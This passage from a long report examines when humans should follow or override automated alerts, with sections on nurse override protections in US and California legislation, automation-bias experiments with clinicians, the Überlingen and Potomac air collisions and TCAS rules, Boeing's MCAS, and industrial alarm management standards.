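Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is more hopeful about the technology but shares part of the complaint. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that sepsis models can pick up gradual changes that a nurse would struggle to piece together. But he worries that developers build such tools without nurses and then hand them over.

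### Laws to protect staff who override

Legislators have concentrated on clinicians' fear of being punished for overriding. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the US Senate in October 2025. According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill would require employers to allow timely overrides and forbid them to retaliate against clinicians who override a recommendation appropriately or report a safety concern. It would also require training and a committee to oversee the software. The bill went to a Senate committee and had made no further progress by May 2026.

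The federal bill limits the sharing of data that identify the clinician who made an override. But according to congress.wiki, these records could still be disclosed in a malpractice case. A nurse could therefore be protected from their employer and still have reason to avoid leaving a record of disagreement.

California came closer to passing such a law. The 18 June version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against staff who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, a clinical system's output. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Because the bill protected both choices, a hospital couldn't push nurses towards one by punishing the other.

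The bill was weaker by then. An April version required hospitals to notify staff in writing that they may override. The June version let staff ask for a list of the systems in use and for information about each one. That is a poor substitute for someone in Beebe's position, who would have to suspect that she had a choice before she thought to ask. The word "solely" was also a compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) records that the bill's author accepted it in April, along with a clause preserving each worker's duty to meet the standard of care. With that word in the bill, an employer could defend a dismissal by showing that the override was only one of its reasons.

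Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Azra Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that he objected because the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The difficulty is real, and the compromise had made it worse. The commissioner would have to judge a nurse's care to tell whether a hospital had punished the nurse solely for overriding an alert or for giving poor care.

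Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when such software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed staff. California laws signed in September usually take effect the following January, so nurses could not yet rely on this one in early December 2026. Bihorac argues that leaving judgement with clinicians doesn't settle what happens to those who resist a system the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which were meant to protect health workers.

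Some other state laws have a different purpose. Washington's House Bill 2155, in force since 11 June 2026, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as nurses, according to the Washington State Nurses Association's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026). The law may protect patients from confusion, but it doesn't obviously help a nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert.

A union contract can protect staff without a new statute, because a nurse disciplined in breach of it can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator. The union and the hospital could choose an arbitrator who understands clinical work, which would answer Newsom's objection. But a contract clause on overriding doesn't help once the nurse has been laid off. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports a union's claim that AI led directly to layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx.

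### Why hospitals objected

Opponents of California's bill included the state's hospital association, Kaiser Permanente and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. They argued that its definitions were broad enough to cover basic medication alerts and long-established scoring tools. They also said the bill would "undermine patient safety systems" and impair oversight of clinical quality.

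The most serious objection to override rights is that they could weaken oversight. The studies of bail, hiring and retail showed that overrides can make decisions worse, so a hospital needs to be able to correct a nurse who repeatedly dismisses true alerts. If every correction could lead to a complaint of retaliation, managers might stop reviewing overrides. The bill's supporters could answer that it left the standard of care intact, so a hospital could still act on a bad decision but couldn't punish disagreement alone.

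The argument about cost is weaker. The University of California estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost it about $30 million a year, but California Assembly attributes this mainly to collecting detailed information from software suppliers. Enforcing the ban on retaliation would have cost the Labor Commissioner's office a little over $300,000 a year. The state could have kept the ban and dropped most of the paperwork.

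### Automation bias

Even a nurse with every legal protection may follow a wrong alert because it doesn't look wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010 and explained the bias largely by how people use their attention. People with several tasks tend to spend less effort checking the one that a machine appears to be handling.

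In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events needing a response and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

Sometimes the aid gave no prompt when a gauge showed an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. Those who missed them made errors of omission, failing to act because nothing had prompted them. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Following a system's recommendation despite better evidence against it is called an error of commission.

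A nurse who doesn't examine a deteriorating patient because no alert has appeared makes an error of omission. A nurse who gives fluids to a patient with failed kidneys because the protocol calls for them may be making an error of commission. But a nurse who knows the fluids are dangerous and gives them for fear of discipline isn't showing automation bias. The students had no employer to fear, so the experiment separates the psychological cause from the workplace ones.

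Professional experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
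| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on those cases would conclude that experience made no difference. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who has trained others for years, told the Journal that newer nurses, too, often trust the algorithm over what they observe.

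### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

More recent experiments report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because of how they count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25%. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper counts those 38 as automation bias, which gives a rate of 7% of all 560 assessments.

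But in most of those 560 assessments, the experts could not have made this error, for example because the AI was right. So the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

The same arithmetic applies to a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The AI still improved more diagnoses than it worsened, because it made so few mistakes. A sepsis score whose alerts are mostly false would give staff many more errors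 to follow.

A supporting citation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians kept 92% of their own correct answers if it gave no supporting citation, but only 35% if it gave one. When the model was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one.

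So physicians who saw a supporting citation accepted good corrections 77% of the time and gave up correct answers 65% of the time, barely distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and they may have been more likely to see support for an answer they already found convincing. The citations may therefore have caused only part of the difference.

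### Explanations, training and accountability

Clinicians can be misled by a faulty AI model even when the software explains its output, though many designers hope explanations will help them catch more errors. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems, using chest X-rays among other information. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A well-designed model raised this to between 76% and 78%, but a deliberately biased one lowered it to 62%. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not eliminate this drop in accuracy. An explanation helps clinicians catch an error only if they can recognise a bad explanation, and a busy reader may take its presence as a sign that somebody has already checked.

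Training hasn't solved the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases and advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group received sound advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was more than 20 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the effect that remained was clearly substantial.

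Another possible safeguard is to ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. AI Consilium describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial compared overall diagnostic performance, so it doesn't show how well either order protects against wrong advice.

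In a follow-up in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer automation errors. What people must answer for seems to matter. Staff with a target like the one reported at naviHealth must answer for staying close to the estimate, which gives them a reason not to look for its mistakes.

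## Aviation: which instruction to follow when they conflict

Airline pilots can receive opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and an onboard computer within seconds. International rules now require them to follow the computer. Aviation adopted this rule after a collision in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed the computer. In hospitals, by contrast, the clinician usually has the final say over an alert, at least officially.

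### How TCAS works

The computer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It works independently of air traffic control by querying nearby aircraft's transponders, radio devices that reply with each aircraft's altitude. It uses the replies to estimate how soon another aircraft will come too close.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the two kinds of alert that TCAS issues. A traffic advisory, which is a voice saying "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is a command such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", usually issued 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The commands are only vertical because TCAS measures the direction of other aircraft too coarsely to recommend a turn.

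When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that if one crew receives a command to climb, the other receives a command to descend. Although these commands are called "advisories", the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expects crews to comply with them immediately.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev had 69 people on board and the Boeing two, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, was controlling both aircraft from Zurich. One controller was working two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert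 about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

The flight recorders, whose timings the aviation journalist David Learmount summarises, show how the last minute went.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. Its crew then receives a TCAS command to climb, and the Boeing's crew receives one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys. |
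| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew receives a command to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew receives a command to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people. |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about either TCAS command, repeated his instruction, and Learmount suggests this may have reinforced the crew's decision to descend. His instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS commands would have worked if both crews had followed them.

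Many Americans blamed the Russian pilots for the Ueberlingen collision. James Albright, a pilot, calls this unfair in his account of the accident, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, but he says the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the point. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators called the ICAO rules ambiguous and found that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The investigators criticized Skyguide most sharply.

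The danger was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller confused them and told the wrong one to descend. Its captain followed the controller despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other crew followed TCAS and also descended. ICAO still hadn't settled which instruction pilots should follow 17 months later, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, killing everyone on board.

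### Why the computer has priority

In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if the controller has said otherwise, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The crew tells the controller as soon as it can. From then on, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. In Hohfeld's terms, the advisory suspends the controller's power to give that aircraft instructions.

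OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, summarises the few exceptions as cases where a greater danger threatens the aircraft, such as hitting the ground or stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air too steeply). The pilot usually learns of these dangers from another cockpit warning, so the exceptions seldom depend on a general feeling that TCAS is wrong.

The main argument for the rule is that coordinated commands work only if both crews comply. If two aircraft are at the same altitude and have 25 seconds to act, each can climb or descend 625 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual rate for an advisory.

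| First aircraft, told to climb | Second aircraft, told to descend | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,250 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 625 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

A crew that ignores the command halves the gap between the aircraft, and a crew that does the opposite removes it. In the bottom row, the first crew's choice is fatal because the second crew correctly obeys its own command. A nurse who withholds fluids doesn't usually make a colleague's correct action dangerous in this way.

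This explains why all pilots should follow the same source, but not why that source should be TCAS, since a rule that everyone must obey the controller would also prevent the outcome in the bottom row. TCAS is the better choice partly because it updates about once a second, faster than a controller's radar, and reaches both cockpits without anyone having to speak on a busy radio channel. It also usually intervenes only after ordinary air traffic control has failed to keep the aircraft apart, and a controller who has just overlooked a conflict is a poor choice to overrule the backup. According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators similarly reasoned that TCAS was a last line of defence whose design allowed only one response to a resolution advisory.

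Most encounters don't involve two coordinated commands. In the largest recent European study, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the rest, the other aircraft may have had no collision-avoidance system, or its system may have calculated that no manoeuvre was necessary. The rule still makes sense in those encounters, because a pilot with seconds to act can't find out whether the other aircraft has also received an advisory.

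### How often pilots comply

That study was *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Michalski and Drozdowski checked a year of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace, including 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the industry's usual criteria, pilots were following 38% of them correctly after eight seconds. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, also highlighted a figure of 34% for pilots who went in the opposite direction.

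The 34% figure is mostly due to the criteria. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute can't level off immediately, so it may still be climbing after eight seconds even if the pilot reacted promptly. The usual criteria count this as flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski tried a second method that allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration. With this method, only 1% of responses were opposite to the command, 55% were correct, and 31% were in the right direction but too weak.

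Even so, after eight seconds, pilots were correctly following only about a quarter of the commands to climb or descend by the usual criteria, and just under a third by the second method. The consequences are harder to measure because few encounters were really close. In the close encounters with a command to climb, the two crews that followed it passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for the 17 crews that didn't respond. Two crews are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the difference is in the direction expected from the system's design.

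The study didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply, but distrust is one possible reason. According to the NTSB, pilots and controllers often consider an advisory unnecessary when one aircraft is climbing or descending fast but is about to level off a safe 1,000 feet from the other. Measured compliance also depends on how much of the manoeuvre has to be correct to count. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but for all of it in only 68% of runs.

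Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft can carry out the command automatically. When the autopilot is on, the aircraft follows the command unless the pilot disconnects the autopilot, whereas pilots of older aircraft must fly the manoeuvre themselves. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. Airbus fitted automatic responses to its A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to the news site 50 Sky Shades.

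In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic execution raised the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", where an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Perhaps pilots took over when they saw the autopilot heading towards the traffic they were meant to avoid. If so, automation helped with slow reactions but made pilots more likely to override the right manoeuvre when it looked wrong.

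### Alerts that a controller must pass on

TCAS warns the pilot, while air traffic controllers have separate alerts that are more like hospital ones, because the person who receives the alert has to persuade someone else to act. A conflict alert sounds when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning sounds when an aircraft is too low for the terrain. The controller decides whether the danger is real and radios the pilot, who flies the manoeuvre. The nurse at Duke who phoned a physician about a sepsis alert had a similar job.

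FAA rules make warning the pilot a first priority, but only once the controller recognises that the aircraft is in an unsafe position. The controller therefore filters alerts and must pass on the ones that look real. A full warning gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, a manoeuvre, and ends with the word "immediately".

Many of these alerts need no action. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 44% at facilities nearer to airports. They estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at the centres were nuisances.

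The NTSB cites a much higher range for conflict alerts, 81% to 87%, from an earlier report by the same researchers. The difference seems to come from what counts as a nuisance. When controllers acted, they had started before the alert in 67% of cases. Counting those alerts as nuisances too raises the 44% figure to about 81% and the 62% figure to about 87%. But an alert that arrives just after the controller notices a problem is also evidence that the software detects real conflicts. A hospital would face the same choice when classifying sepsis alerts for patients already on antibiotics.

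In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether false alerts made controllers slower to respond to true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, of which 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

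This study found no sign of alarm fatigue, unlike the study of nurses in children's intensive care. One likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar, so they can check an alert at a glance instead of relying on their general opinion of the system. A nurse down the corridor has to walk to the room to check an alert. Also, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with one in seven in the sepsis example.

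The result may not hold for a much worse system. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined one in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. A controller there could reasonably expect the next alert to be false. The comparison by Wickens and colleagues is also only a correlation across facilities, which differ in traffic and staffing.

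Nuisance alerts can do harm even if controllers stay attentive, because managers may switch the warnings off. The FAA had blocked low-altitude warnings around Guam's airport to stop nuisance alerts. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early and hit a hill about three miles from the runway, killing 228 people. Because the warnings were blocked, the controller on duty received no alert to pass on to the crew. Investigators listed the blocked warning as a contributing factor.

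### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The controller had received a conflict alert 26 seconds earlier.

The controller was talking to another helicopter when the alert sounded. About six seconds later he asked the Army helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone switch while he was speaking and blocked most of that instruction. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The controller approved the request 15 seconds before the collision. The NTSB concludes that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a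 line of distant lights.

The NTSB says the controller should have issued a safety alert to both crews instead of asking a question. It attributes his choice to workload, since asking a question takes less thought than working out where the traffic is and what each pilot should do. He was handling both helicopters and airliners, jobs the tower could have split between two people.

Conflict alerts were common at this tower. Five separate alerts sounded in the 18 minutes before the accident, and all looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026), who led the investigation's work on controllers' performance, calls desensitisation a concern. It may have lowered the controller's sense of urgency. But he responded within seconds, even with another conversation to finish, so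 the accident is better evidence of an inadequate warning than of an ignored one. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the alerts reflect severity, but it attributed the accident more to a helicopter route too close to the runway approach and to a system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

The airliner's TCAS gave its crew only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision. TCAS does not issue climb or descend commands when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet. Designers chose that limit partly because early equipment couldn't distinguish aircraft in the air from those waiting on the ground, and so produced needless commands. Later transponders can make the distinction, but nobody lowered the limit. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue commands at lower altitudes reduced the risk of collision by more than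 90%.

### Limits that yield and limits that don't

A pilot can physically disobey a TCAS instruction. Aircraft makers also had to decide whether a pilot can overrule the software that moves the control surfaces, and the two largest chose differently.

In normal operation, Airbus software prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, rolling it beyond 67 degrees or pulling up hard enough to overstress it, even if the pilot moves the control stick as far as it goes. On the Boeing 777, software resists a bank steeper than 35 degrees by pushing back through the control wheel, but the pilot can exceed the limit by pushing harder. This makes an override possible but tiring, much as a hospital might require staff to type a reason before overriding a risk score.

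The argument for Airbus's design is that it lets a frightened pilot get the most out of the aircraft without having to judge where the safe limit is. Supporters of Boeing's design argue that engineers can't foresee every emergency. They cite a China Airlines 747, an older model without these protections, that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew's recovery subjected the aircraft to around twice the force it was designed to withstand in normal service. It was badly damaged but everyone survived, though nobody knows whether a gentler recovery would have worked.

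Both designs need accurate data. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the software dropped its protection against stalling. The crew held the nose too high, stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots who usually can't exceed a limit may get little practice at staying within it themselves. They also have to notice, during an emergency, that the software has stopped enforcing the limit.

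### MCAS and the override on paper

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a right to override can be useless to a crew that can't identify what to override. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

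Pilots could counter MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down, with a switch on the control wheel, or stop it with two cut-out switches between the seats. Boeing assumed they would recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a known fault, and start responding within about four seconds. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS soon after take-off. The crew also faced a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing 189 people. The previous day, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed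 safely. The override therefore worked, but only if someone could work out from confusing symptoms which switches to use.

Boeing and the FAA then told pilots about the procedure. When a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, the crew used the cut-out switches. These also disabled the electric motor that could have moved the tail back, so the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand. They had left the engines at take-off power, and the plane was then flying so fast that the force on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

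The Lion Air crew had the means to override MCAS but didn't know what was wrong. The Ethiopian crew had a good idea of the problem, but by then the approved override was too hard to carry out. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, with limited force, so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls. These changes made overrides easier and less necessary, which was probably more useful than giving pilots another instruction.

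### Captain and dispatcher

US airlines also divide authority over slower decisions between two people, the captain and a federally licensed dispatcher on the ground. They plan the flight together, and the dispatcher monitors the weather, fuel and route. Both must agree that the flight is safe before it leaves. If either later believes that the flight can't continue safely as planned, it must not carry on towards its destination unless the captain judges that there is no safer course.

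So the captain and dispatcher must both agree before a flight can leave, and either can stop it. This one-way override favours staying on the ground, which suits a decision where a needless delay costs money but a wrong departure could kill people. It also protects the more cautious of the two, because a captain who wants to leave can't overrule a dispatcher who disagrees. Adam Hart apparently had no such power to stop the fluids at St. Rose.

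In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the captain may break any rule to the extent that safety requires, without first getting the dispatcher's consent. The dispatcher has emergency powers too, but mainly for when the captain can't be reached. Whoever uses these powers must send a written report afterwards, whereas the Home Office's officials had to explain a rejection as they made it.

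### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

The biggest difference between TCAS and a sepsis alert is the time available to act. TCAS needs a fixed rule about which instruction to follow because two crews with half a minute to act can't discuss who is right. A sepsis alert usually leaves enough time for a nurse to examine the patient and call a physician. A hospital that copied the TCAS rule for sepsis would give up that discussion even though it usually has time for it.

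The hazard is also much better defined than sepsis. Two aircraft either pass too close or they don't, and TCAS measures their distance and altitude directly. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has sepsis even after the patient has gone home, and a sepsis score infers the risk from whatever the record contains. A pilot who follows a needless advisory typically moves a few hundred feet and returns to the assigned altitude, while two litres of intravenous fluid given needlessly are much harder to reverse.

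Resolution advisories are also rare. Michalski and Drozdowski's recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial advisories, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot flying 800 hours a year in that airspace would receive one roughly every nine years. Airlines can reasonably ask pilots to obey such a rare instruction instantly, and pilots rehearse doing so in simulators. Few hospitals could give every nurse comparable practice, especially nurses covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. Even with this training, European pilots often responded too weakly or too late.

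Hospitals may find aviation's exceptions easier to adopt than its rule. Pilots know in advance that a stall or rising ground takes priority over TCAS, so they don't have to debate this during an emergency. A sepsis protocol could likewise list kidney failure as an exception to giving fluids. A nurse who found a dialysis catheter would then be following the protocol by withholding the fluids, and would not need to override it.

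## Industrial control: alarms with assigned responses and rules for bypassing protection

In a well-run refinery, chemical plant or power station, engineers decide before installing an alarm how the operator should respond to it. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the main standard for these alarms, ISA-18.2. IEC 62682 is the international equivalent.

The ISA-18.2 standard, quoted in the Control Global article *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal telling the operator that equipment has failed or the process has become abnormal, in a way "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, explains that a message meant for an engineer or a manager is therefore not an alarm, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped when it was supposed to. Software can also record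 a high reading, or act on it automatically, without alerting anyone. Siemens (2021), which makes control systems, calls it a cardinal rule that engineers should not set up an alarm if ignoring it would have no unacceptable consequences.

The chest-worn sensor at UC Davis would have failed this test when nurses first asked about it, because managers had not decided how quickly anyone had to respond.

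### Working out one alarm

Plants apply the definition through a review called rationalisation. According to ISA, reviewers compare each proposed alarm with the plant's written criteria. If it qualifies, they document its cause, its consequence, the operator's action and the set point (the reading at which the alarm sounds), then give it a priority and a class. In the process described by Rockwell Automation, another supplier, reviewers choose the set point near the end, after working out how long the operator needs to act.

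Suppose a petrol tank is 15 metres high, and a pump raises the level by two metres an hour during a delivery. Deliveries normally stop at 13.5 metres. If the level reaches 14.5 metres, a separate automatic system closes the inlet valve. The table shows what the reviewers might record for a high-level alarm.

| Question | Entry for the tank |
|---|---|
| Is it a valid alarm? | Yes, because the operator can still stop the delivery |
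| What happens if nobody responds? | The automatic system interrupts the delivery; if it fails, petrol overflows and may ignite |
| What is the likely cause? | The pump has not stopped, or a valve has sent the delivery to the wrong tank |
| How can the operator confirm it? | Compare the level with the tank's second gauge |
| What should the operator do? | Stop the pump; if it keeps running, send a colleague to close the valve by hand |
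| How long does that take? | 15 minutes, including the walk to the valve |
| What is its priority? | High |
| Who owns it? | The control-room operator for the storage tanks |
| At what level should it sound? | 13.8 metres |

The last entry follows from the others. The level rises half a metre in 15 minutes, so the alarm has to sound by 14.0 metres for the operator to finish before the automatic system acts at 14.5 metres. An alarm set below 13.5 metres would go off during every normal delivery. Setting it at 13.8 metres gives the operator six more minutes than setting it at 14.0. If the plant later installs a pump twice as fast, the level will rise from 13.8 to 14.5 metres in ten and a half minutes, which is too little time for the operator. Somebody must therefore repeat the review whenever the equipment changes.

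Reviewers have to decide on the response before they can calculate this set point, but a hospital can choose a sepsis threshold without deciding what nurses will do about an alert.

The review's results can also help operators. According to exida, the standards endorse alarm response procedures, which give operators written guidance on handling a particular alarm. Similar guidance could have helped Melissa Beebe when she received a sepsis alert and had no way to find out what had caused it.

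### How many alarms, and who may silence them

Each alarm in a plant may be justified on its own, but together they can still be too many for one person to handle. ISA-18.2 therefore suggests alarm targets for each operator's console, most of which resemble those in EEMUA 191, a British guide.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average number of alarms | About one every ten minutes, and at most two |
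| Alarms in the busiest ten minutes | No more than ten |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Less than 1% |
| Split by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

One alarm every ten minutes is about 144 a day for one operator, fewer than the 187 audible alarms a day from a single intensive care bed in San Francisco. The targets are based more on industry surveys and judgement than on experiments, and they assume that most responses are short. If every alarm took 15 minutes to handle, like the tank alarm, 144 alarms would require 36 hours of work a day.

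The targets apply to all the alarms an operator receives. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the second edition of ISA-18.2, covers every alarm presented through the control system, including those from fire and gas detectors and from separately purchased equipment. If three hospital committees separately approved alerts for sepsis, falls and deterioration, the combined alerts could easily overload a nurse even if no single committee had approved too many.

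Operators also need to be able to silence an alarm that isn't helping. ISA-18.2 lets them "shelve" it, which hides it for a limited time before the system restores it. Engineers can program the system to suppress an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that staff have switched off. If an instrument needs repair, the plant can take its alarm out of service under a maintenance procedure, which normally requires authorisation. Stricter conditions can apply depending on the class that reviewers assign to an alarm. For example, a plant might let operators shelve a routine alarm freely but require a supervisor's approval for one that protects against an explosion.

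Operators can see a list of the shelved alarms, which helps the next shift. Nurses may have no such list of muted sepsis alerts.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept one unit running, and about five hours later it exploded, injuring 26 people and causing about £48 million of damage.

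The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but couldn't leave through its normal outlet. It eventually spilled into the flare system, which burns off excess gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

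In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, about one every five seconds for each operator. Nobody can read an alarm, find its cause and respond in that time. It is also hard to find the few alarms that matter in a list of 275, and the refinery had given too many alarms a high priority.

HSE also found that the control-room screens gave no proper overview of the process. Operators could look at one part of the unit at a time, but no display compared how much liquid was entering with how much was leaving. That comparison could have revealed the problem even though the valve's indicator was wrong. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but not the missing information.

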